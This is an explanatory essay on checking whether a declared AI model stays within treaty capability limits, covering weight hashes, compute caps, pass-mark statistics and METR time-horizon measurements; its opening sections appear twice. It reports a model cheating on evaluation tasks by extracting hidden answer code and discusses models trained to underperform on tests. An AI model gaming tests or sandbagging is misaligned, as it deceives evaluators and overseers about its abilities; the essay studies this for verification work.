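# Checking a Declared AI Model Against Treaty Capability Limits Without Disclosing Its Weights

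## What a treaty check on a declared model has to establish

In a treaty check on an AI model, one state or an international body would confirm that another state's model stays within agreed limits. Treaties could limit many things about AI, such as the chips a country owns, the size of its training runs, or how it uses finished systems. A capability limit is a rule that no model may perform above a stated level on a stated kind of task, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

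States want a way to check compliance with a capability limit before they agree to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives the usual reason, which is that a government that holds back its own AI programme without knowing whether its rivals do the same may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. The same problem arose in arms control for missiles and warheads. AI adds a difficulty, because the state whose model is being examined (the tested state) will not hand over the model, and the foreign state or international body that examines it (the inspecting side) will not hand over its test questions.

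### Weights, commitments and declared models

An AI model that writes text and computer code consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. A computer repeatedly runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The program that runs the weights is short by comparison, so anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for months of training. For that reason, no state would send its weights abroad for examination.

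The tested state can identify its model without disclosing the weights by sending a fingerprint of the file. A cryptographic hash function, of which SHA-256 is the best known, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit of the file gives an unrecognisably different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to build a second file that matches it. Suppose the tested state trains a model with weights W and publishes c = H(W), where H is the hash function. The string c is called a commitment, and a declared model is one that a state has reported under the treaty and identified in this way. On the day of the test, the machine that runs the model computes the hash of the file the state has loaded. If the result equals c, the file is the declared one, whereas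 a weaker model substituted by the state would give a different string.

The hash gives the inspecting side only 256 bits of information about a file that may fill hundreds of gigabytes. The inspecting side can use the same method to commit to its test questions in advance, so that it cannot swap them after seeing how the model did. A short file that someone might guess, such as an answer key, needs a random string added before hashing, or the other side could try candidates until one matched. The declaring side's commitment should also cover the code that runs the model, since the same weights can behave differently under different code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes hashing both the weights and the code.

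A hash function scrambles its input, so the hash of a model that can design a weapon looks as random as the hash of one that can't. Rounding off the last decimal place of a single weight changes the hash completely, though the model behaves as before. A matching hash therefore establishes which model is on the machine, but the inspectors still have to run the model on test inputs to learn how capable it is.

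### Capping compute or capping capability

Most proposals for AI treaties avoid this second step by limiting compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) focused their survey on training runs above a FLOP threshold and data centres above a permitted size, and estimated the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to superintelligence development, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that restricts the scale of training.

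Regulating compute has advantages. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, they draw power that an outsider can measure, and an inspector can stop a run that is heading over the limit before it finishes. But states fear what the finished model can do, and compute tracks that only loosely. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report calls training compute "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability.

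Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and capability. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the case in which algorithmic progress drastically raises the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. In an invented example where the compute needed to reach a certain level of ability halves every year, a treaty cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP would, after three years, permit models that would have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the day of signing. The parties could lower the cap each year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and the laboratories with the best evidence would have the strongest reasons to keep it secret. A cap on the main training run also leaves out later training and the compute a model uses when it runs, and Scher and Thiergart themselves expect that agreements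 may one day have to deal with both.

A capability cap limits the feared ability directly. It treats equally capable models alike, however much compute their training took, and it doesn't restrict a huge but harmless model. But ability is much harder to measure than training compute. A model can score low because it lacks the skill, because the examiners prompted it poorly, or because its owner trained it to fail. Examiners also can't test a model until it has been trained, and by then a dangerous model may already exist. I expect a serious treaty would include both kinds of limit, with the compute limit as an early warning.

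## What a treaty check on a declared model has to establish

In a treaty check on an AI model, one state or an international body would confirm that another state's model stays within agreed limits. Treaties could limit many things about AI, including the chips a country owns, the size of its training runs, and how it uses finished systems. A capability limit is a rule that no model may perform above a stated level on a stated kind of task, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding a novice through making a pathogen.

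States want a way to check compliance with a treaty limit on AI capabilities before they sign it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND: a government that restrains its AI programme without knowing whether its rivals do the same may put itself at a strategic disadvantage. Arms control faced the same problem with missiles and warheads. AI adds a difficulty, because the state whose model is being examined (the tested state) will not hand over the model, and the foreign state or international body examining it (the inspecting side) will not hand over its test questions.

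### Weights, commitments and declared models

An AI model that writes text and computer code consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the model on a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The program that runs the finished weights is short by comparison. Anyone who copies the weights therefore has the model without paying to train it, so no state would willingly send them to a rival for examination.

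The tested state can send a fingerprint of the weights file instead of the file itself. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256, the best-known one. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an unrecognisably different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to build a second file that matches it. The state publishes c = H(W), where W is the model's weights and H is the hash function. This string is called a commitment, and a declared model is one that a state has reported under the treaty and identified by such a commitment. During the test, the machine that runs the model computes the hash of whatever file the state has loaded. If the result equals c, the file is the declared one, whereas a weaker model substituted for it would give a different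 string.

A hash of the weights gives the inspecting side only 256 bits about a file that may fill hundreds of gigabytes. The inspecting side can also hash its test questions in advance and share the hash, so that it cannot swap them after seeing how the model did. A short file that someone might guess, such as an answer key, needs a random string added before hashing, or the other side could try candidates until one matched. The declaring side should also hash the code that runs the model, since the same weights can behave differently under different code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes hashing both the weights and the code.

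A hash function is designed to scramble its input, so the hash of a model's weights contains no usable information about what the model can do. Rounding one weight in its last decimal place changes the hash completely, though the model behaves almost exactly as before. A matching hash therefore establishes which model is on the machine, but the inspecting side still has to run the model on test inputs to learn how capable it is.

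### Capping compute or capping capability

Many proposals for AI treaties avoid that second step by limiting compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on training runs above a FLOP threshold and data centres above a permitted size. It estimates that the most powerful systems of 2024 were trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that restricts the scale of training. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence under current conditions.

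Regulating compute has practical advantages. Chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, they draw power that an outsider can measure, and an inspector could stop a run heading over the limit before it finishes. But the danger lies in what the finished model can do, which is only loosely related to compute. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report calls training compute "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability.

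Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and capability. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, plans for the possibility that algorithmic progress drastically increases the capability a given amount of compute can produce. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a certain level of ability halves every year. Three years after signing, a treaty cap of 10^25 FLOP would permit models that would have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP at signing. The parties could lower the cap each year, but they would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving, and the laboratories with the best evidence would have strong reasons to keep it secret. A cap on the main training run also leaves out what developers do afterwards. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect that agreements may one day have to cover later training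 and the running of finished models.

A capability cap limits the feared ability directly. It applies equally to models that reached that ability with little or much compute, and it doesn't restrict a huge but harmless model. But ability is much harder to measure than training compute. A model can score low because it lacks the skill, because the examiners tested it badly, or because its owner trained it to fail. Any cut-off will also produce some false passes and false failures. Testing comes later than a compute check, because examiners need a trained model, and by then a dangerous one may already exist. A serious treaty would probably include both kinds of limit, with compute as the early warning. Even then, as Baker and colleagues caution, proving that a model took fewer than X operations or scored below Y does not show that X and Y were the right limits.

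### Three conditions for a valid test

Scher and Thiergart describe what a test between rival states has to achieve. The inspecting side needs confidence that the model being tested is the one that the tested state deploys or the one that a declared training run produced. Both sides need to keep their secrets, chiefly the weights and the test questions. The evaluation, which consists of the tasks, the code that runs them and the rule that scores them, has to measure the property named in the treaty.

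A commitment can largely establish that the tested model is the declared one, provided that someone trustworthy computes the hash. A tested state that computed it on its own unsupervised machine could report the correct hash while running a different model. Scher and Thiergart would therefore compute the hash inside a secure enclave, an isolated region of a processor designed to keep its contents hidden from the machine's owner, and have the chip sign a record of what it ran. They also consider using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak.

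Keeping the test questions secret protects the accuracy of the score as well as property. A state under a capability cap wants its model to score low, so if it had the questions, it could train the model to fail them and keep the ability everywhere else.

Showing that the test measures the right thing is the hardest of these requirements. Scher and Thiergart regard identity and secrecy as mostly narrow technical problems, and estimated that a working comparison of hashes between training, testing and deployment would take one to four years. They describe effective evaluation as a long-term scientific endeavour. In particular, proving that the examiners have drawn out a model's full ability (elicitation) "may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI systems". According to MIRI's summary of the situation as of 2026, capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' means of testing them.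 Thorough testing also conflicts with secrecy, because examiners may need to train the model further or look at its internals, and each extra form of access is another chance for something to leak.

Scher and Thiergart think such a test would need the developer to participate, but not necessarily to be honest. That would be a large change from the practice they describe in 2024, when outside evaluators relied almost entirely on trusting the developer not to work against them.

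### What a pass leaves open

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of rules on large-scale AI into four subgoals, two for what a state has declared and two for what it has not. These subgoals offer a way to see how much of a treaty a test would cover if it met all three conditions.

| Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | Cheating that it addresses |
|---|---|
| Declared models and their outputs came about as claimed | The state submits a weak stand-in, or misreports how it trained the model |
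| Declared models, data and code have the required properties | The declared model exceeds the capability limit |
| The use of known AI data centres is accounted for | The state trains a second model at a known site and logs the hours as something else |
| No actor has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for violations | The state trains a second model where nobody is looking |

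A capability test addresses the second subgoal, depends on the first, and does not help with the other two. A pass is evidence only about the declared model. A state could declare a modest model, submit it honestly, pass, and run a far stronger one elsewhere, and every signature and hash in the procedure would still be correct.

Closing that gap means accounting for chips. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that record such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They judge that the methods based on people could start soonest, and that a state could probably get round the technical ones until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable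 after five years of serious effort.

Scher and Thiergart add a cruder check, watching for signs that a country is using AI far more capable than any it has declared. A powerful model used in an economy or an army may be hard to hide, but two of the most worrying uses, further AI development and cyber operations, may leave much less visible evidence.

### The assumed adversary

These studies all assume that a party may try hard to cheat. Wasil and colleagues assume a party actively hiding its training runs or data centres. Baker and colleagues want methods that work against states determined to conceal violations, and Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. The cheating party therefore has intelligence services, engineers and physical control of its own buildings. MIRI notes that domestic regulators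 seldom face such an opponent, because companies are generally less willing to break the law.

Either side may abuse the check. The tested state may swap the model, coach it to fail or tamper with the machine that computes the hash. The inspecting side may use the visit to steal the weights, or to learn what a rival's military does with them. Scher and Thiergart list stealing a rival's model and evaluating it as one substitute for a cooperative test. Harack and colleagues use the term transparency-security tradeoff for cases where a state believes that the openness needed to prove compliance would make it less safe. They treat this tradeoff as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements they study.

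### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of the start of December 2026, no treaty in force limits the capabilities of AI models. The two most prominent recent arrangements are a voluntary accord among American companies and a dialogue between the United States and China.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, according to *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* in Homeland Security Newswire, written by someone who negotiated binding security agreements with companies for the US government. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. The accord is not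 legally binding, and no foreign state is a party to it.

The dialogue with China came out of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House the same month. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. In its readout, the US also promised a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement has any enforcement or verification mechanism, and classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release.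 This plan is the closest the dialogue comes to testing, but it would not have either side test the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the phrase warrants some caution because it comes from a news aggregator, not from either government's readout. Bessent said the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That rule governs use, so a model of any capability could comply with it. Hours before the meeting, Trump had told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist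 regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

The proposal nearest to a capability cap has come from OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better. He gave no figure for the first limit, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later the company's chief executive and president took up the idea and proposed basing the limits on perplexity and other evaluations, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

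Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p_i to the i-th piece of a text of N pieces, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i). A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a treaty limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

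OpenAI's proposed measure would suit a treaty because it is a single number and needs no secret questions about weapons. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's concession that laboratories cannot easily compare their values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. The company also left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The proposal therefore does not yet meet Scher and Thiergart's conditions on identity and measurement.

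Other recent work proposes limits on hardware or no limit at all. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing production of chips that can train models with production of chips that can only run them, for perhaps ten years. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, adds in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such chips could be set to run only approved models, which would require someone to decide which ones to approve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November with American and Chinese contributors, proposes no cap. It examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into claims that each could check, and describes the mechanisms for doing so as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

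## Turning a capability limit into a pass or fail result

A treaty would probably express a capability limit in ordinary words, such as "no model may be able to break into well-defended computer networks without expert help." Inspectors can't score a model against a sentence like that, so before any test the parties would have to agree on what the ability consists of, which tasks represent it, what counts as solving a task, how high a success rate the treaty allows, and which scores lead to a pass. If they settled any of this after seeing the score, each government would argue for whichever reading suited it.

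### From treaty wording to scored tasks

The definition of the capability has to specify what help the model gets. A model with hacking tools and a week of computer time will break into far more networks than the same model working without tools for an hour. The definition also has to be narrow, because a model's abilities differ widely between fields. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by the length of task they can complete. In a January note on the limits of that measure, METR (2026) reported that models can complete mathematics and software tasks of about the same length, but that the tasks they can complete by looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Checking a cap on "general ability" only with programming tasks would therefore reveal little about a model's other abilities.

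Next the parties need a task class, a large pool of tasks that fit the definition. Examiners draw the test from it at random so that a score on 100 tasks can represent the whole pool. The mix of tasks in the pool can determine whether a model passes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, on the company's own research work, its AI agents had success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These agents would score about 68% on a pool with four monitoring tasks to every code-writing task, and about 36% if the proportions were reversed. Two governments that agreed on a cap of 50% for "AI research tasks" could still disagree about whether these agents exceeded it, so the treaty has to fix the proportions as well as the subject.

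Examiners also have to settle how long a model may work on each task, how much computing it may use, whether partial success counts, and how to treat repeated attempts. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Real attempts are only partly independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retries would help it.

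A treaty test could reasonably follow the same order of work as METR's procedure. METR's staff first choose and adjust the software that connects the model to its tools, using a small development set of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, and check for runs in which it ran out of its computing allowance or found a way to cheat. Several human reviewers examine the suspicious runs before anyone calculates the result. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The two sides of a treaty would have to agree on the reviewers in advance.

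### A limit, a margin and a decision rule

Suppose the treaty says that a model may not solve more than 20% of a task class, and the test has 100 tasks drawn at random, with one attempt at each. Let p be the model's true success rate, the share it would solve if the examiners gave it every task in the class. The number of tasks it solves in the test, X, varies with the luck of the draw. If the tasks are independent, the probability of at most c successes is

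P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(100, k) p^k (1 − p)^(100−k), summed over k from 0 to c,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 100.

The parties can reduce the chance of passing a model at or over the limit by setting the pass mark below it. If they passed any model that solved 20 or fewer, a model exactly at the 20% limit would pass 56% of the time, and a model at 25% would pass 15% of the time. With a pass mark of 13, the formula gives a model at exactly 20% a 4.7% chance of passing, and any model above 20% a smaller one. A model at 25% would pass about once in 400 tests. A pass mark of 14 would raise the chance at the limit to 8%, so 13 is the highest mark that keeps it under the customary 5%.

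This margin disadvantages the tested state. A model with a true rate of 10%, half of what the treaty allows, would score 14 or more about 12% of the time and fail. A model at 15%, also compliant, would fail 65% of the time. The 5% figure is not mathematically required, so governments would have to bargain over it. One that feared a single undetected violation far more than repeated false alarms could argue for 1%, while one with a model at 15% would want a higher figure.

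They would also have to agree on the number of tests. If the tested state could retake the test until it passed, a model at exactly 20% would have a 13% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 38% chance in ten. If the inspecting side could demand a new test whenever it disliked the result, the model at 10% would have a 33% chance of failing at least once in three tests. A treaty can prevent both abuses by fixing the number of tasks, the pass mark and the conditions for a retest before the first test, and by having both sides commit to those terms with a hash, as they do for the test questions.

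### What more tasks buy

A longer test lets the parties shrink the margin without passing more violators. The table uses the highest pass mark at which a model at exactly 20% has less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Tasks | Pass mark | Chance of passing a model at 20% | Chance of failing a model at 15% | Chance of failing a model at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 4.7% | 65% | 12% |
| 200 | 30 | 4.3% | 45% | 1% |
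| 400 | 66 | 4.3% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 178 | 4.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The pass mark rises from 13% to 17.8% of the tasks. The gap between the mark and the limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving the gap takes about four times as many tasks.

Good tasks are scarce, especially long ones. METR (2026) enlarged its test suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a human eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. If the limit were a 20% success rate, a 31-task test could meet the 5% standard only by failing every model that solved more than two tasks. A model that would solve 10% of such tasks on average would fail the test 61% of the time. Rivals who wanted a sharp limit on long, difficult work would need to write several hundred such tasks, keep them secret, and replace them as they leaked.

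For the most dangerous abilities, a treaty might set the permitted success rate close to zero. A model with true success rate p fails all n tasks in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after n straight failures, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred failures out of a hundred leave open a true rate of up to 3%, and the parties would need about 300 straight failures to get below 1%. One success among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, even if the cause was a badly built task that accepted a wrong answer. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, since the estimate would need many more tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones.

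These figures all assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks often come in families, such as five break-ins that all depend on the same type of software flaw. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ measures how strongly results within a family are correlated. With 100 tasks in 20 families of five, and ρ at 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the test provides about as much information as 33 independent tasks. A pass mark of 13 would then pass a model whose true success rate is exactly 20% about 17% of the time instead of 4.7%. The inspecting side might not notice until it had tested several models.

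### How unsettled the measurements are

The best-known general measure of AI ability shows how far current practice is from supporting a sharp legal limit. METR calls it the time horizon. It hires skilled people to do each task in its suite, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time t rises. The curve is logistic, which can be written as

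p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t))),

where a and b are the two numbers that the fit adjusts. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is one half, which works out as e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b), so if b is 1 it is a quarter of the 50% figure. METR stresses that the horizon describes the difficulty of tasks for humans, and that an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster than two hours.

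A time horizon would be tempting for treaty drafters, since it is a single number in familiar units. In June 2026, though, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

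| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Under a treaty that capped the horizon at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would comply if examiners counted cheating as failure and looked only at the central estimate, but it would exceed the cap on either of the other calculations. It would also fail under a rule like the one for the 100 tasks, which requires good evidence that the true value is below the limit, because even the most favourable interval extends to 40 hours.

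Counting cheating as failure makes sense when a company wants credit for its model, since the company shouldn't get credit for answers the model obtained by cheating. Under a treaty cap, however, the tested state wants a low score, so it benefits from every attempt that examiners throw out. And if the treaty limits hacking, a model that breaks into the test to find the answers has shown some of the ability being limited. The fairest rule may be to repair the faulty task and run it again, though that lengthens the test and requires the two sides to agree that the task was faulty. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the two sides would have to negotiate that wording too.

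METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its competitors, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. A treaty inspector could use the trend, but the scores would come from the party under inspection.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, few remain for it to fail, so the position of the curve depends on a handful of results. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans add more uncertainty. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting these errors could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The true figure for a model measured at 20 hours could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 20 hours.

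The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cap set in that flat range would separate models that barely differ in ability.

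METR published an update on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. So the new tasks probably extend the range of the measure, but they are unlikely to make it precise enough for a legal limit.

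The update also included work that a program can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff judge them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. Tasks like these are closer to what worries governments about AI speeding up its own development. But human judges have nationalities, so a treaty that relied on their ratings would have to choose them as carefully as the tasks.

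### Whether a test can show that an ability is missing

Critics of capability limits can point out that the treaty requires evidence that a model lacks a capability, while tests are better at showing that it has one. Breaking into a single network proves that a model can do it, but if it fails on a hundred networks, we learn only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time it was given.

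Examiners can partly address this by widening the margin. Suppose they believe that their methods bring out at least 60% of a model's real success rate. A model at the 20% limit might then succeed on only 12% of the test tasks, so the pass mark has to be low enough that a model with that test rate would probably fail. With 100 tasks, that lowers the mark from 13 successes to 6. The tested state again bears the risk of this caution, because a compliant model with a true rate of 10%, also showing 60% of its ability, would have a test rate of about 6% and fail 39% of the time. A longer test would reduce that figure, as before.

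This works only if someone can justify the 60%. It allows for somewhat unskilled examiners, but a model that its owner has trained to fail may show 5% of its ability or none. No usable margin covers that case, so it has to be addressed through elicitation.

A capability test can be backed by a second limit that doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and training compute is the main candidate. A model trained to fail a hacking test still needed chips and electricity to train. If inspectors can show that it used far less compute than any model known to be dangerous, a low score becomes easier to believe. Scher and Thiergart also used a training-compute threshold in their example policies. They thought that ideal coordination might restrict dangerous development on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, but they used compute as a stand-in because the field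 does not yet understand safety well enough. Better algorithms gradually undermine compute limits, but these limits fail for different reasons from a test. A state that wanted to cheat would need both a model that hides its ability and either a hidden training run or a much more efficient way of training.

Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfect measurement would not show that the limit was well chosen. A 20% cap on network break-ins limits how often each attempt succeeds, but a model can make many attempts. Ten thousand copies of a model with a 19% success rate, each aimed at a different target of that difficulty, would succeed about 1,900 times. If governments fear the total number of break-ins, they need a limit on use as well, or a much lower cap.

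A test score can also overstate what a model does in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' work. It finds that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The forecasts are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. His adjustments are debatable, and everyday office work is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from a model. But if the gap is anywhere near that size, a cap copied from a test score could forbid models that do much less in practice than the score suggests.

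### Acting on a doubtful result

Many compliant models would score above the pass mark of 13, so a score above it does not by itself prove cheating. To show a violation as firmly as the pass mark shows compliance, the examiners would need at least 28 successes, a score that a model at exactly 20% reaches 3.4% of the time. Scores from 14 to 27 support neither conclusion, but a treaty with only two verdicts would count them as failures. A model at exactly 20% would score in that range 92% of the time, and a model at 15% would do so 65% of the time.

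Repeated testing makes a wrongful failure under such a rule more likely. If a state's model has a true rate of 10% and takes the 100-task test every year, the state has a 73% chance of at least one wrongful failure in ten years. If each failure brought sanctions, compliant states would have good reason to leave the treaty.

The easiest response is a longer retest on new tasks, since the tested state may have learned something from the old ones. The retest needs its own pass mark, because it gives a violator a second chance to pass. Suppose a model passes by solving at most 13 of the first 100 tasks or, failing that, at most 66 of a further 400. A model that solves exactly 20% of such tasks on average would then pass one or the other about 8.7% of the time, above the 5% the parties had agreed. Marks of 11 and 65 lower this to about 4.4%. The parties should choose the size and pass mark of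 the retest when they choose those of the first test.

If the retest is also unclear, examiners could ask for wider access: longer sessions with the model, the reasoning it writes before it answers, or records of how the company uses it. Wider access doesn't always settle the matter. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions on risk and say where they rested on redacted material, but outsiders could not check the reasoning. An international inspector would face the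 same difficulty with higher stakes, because a third country asked to support sanctions would have to trust conclusions it could not check.

The remaining decision is political, and the treaty should assign it to a named body with a deadline. Baker and colleagues treat acting on ambiguous findings as part of designing the wider regime, separate from the technical work of detection. They suggest that a state's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a procedural violation, and that other parties could presume the state is hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A state that refused a retest would then be in breach whatever its model could do. They would also require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that one government could not use the verification system against a rival. In their example of a rule on dangerous models, developers must reduce the risks,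 and show through further tests that they have done so, before large-scale deployment. A similar pause on deployment would suit a score between 14 and 27, because it limits the harm from a real violation and burdens an innocent state much less than sanctions would.

The body could also draw on evidence from outside the test, such as staff interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. A score of 20 is more suspicious if an engineer has reported that the company trained its model to fail, and less suspicious if the state's chips are all accounted for and the interviews turn up nothing.

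### Whether the threat of detection is enough

How good the test has to be depends partly on what states stand to gain by cheating. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 study by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines this with a game-theoretic model of two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. At the start, each state decides how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what its domestic policy requires. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, and neither can directly observe whether the other has complied.

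In the model, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating without any inspection, but it does not deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first. Deterring such a state requires detecting the cheating and punishing it, and punishment deters less as AGI approaches because less time remains to impose it.

A calculation much simpler than RAND's model shows why. Suppose a state gains 10 units by cheating, other states detect it with probability d, and punishment takes away 4 units for every year left before AGI. The state expects to lose by cheating if 4 × d × (years left) is greater than 10. If d is 50%, punishment deters cheating while more than five years remain. Raising d to 95% deters it until about 2.6 years remain. With two years left, even certain detection would take away only 8 units, so no improvement in the test could deter cheating.

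The value of d depends on the whole inspection system, including chip accounting, because a state can also cheat with a model it never declares. A capability test with a 4.7% false pass rate therefore does not make d 95%.

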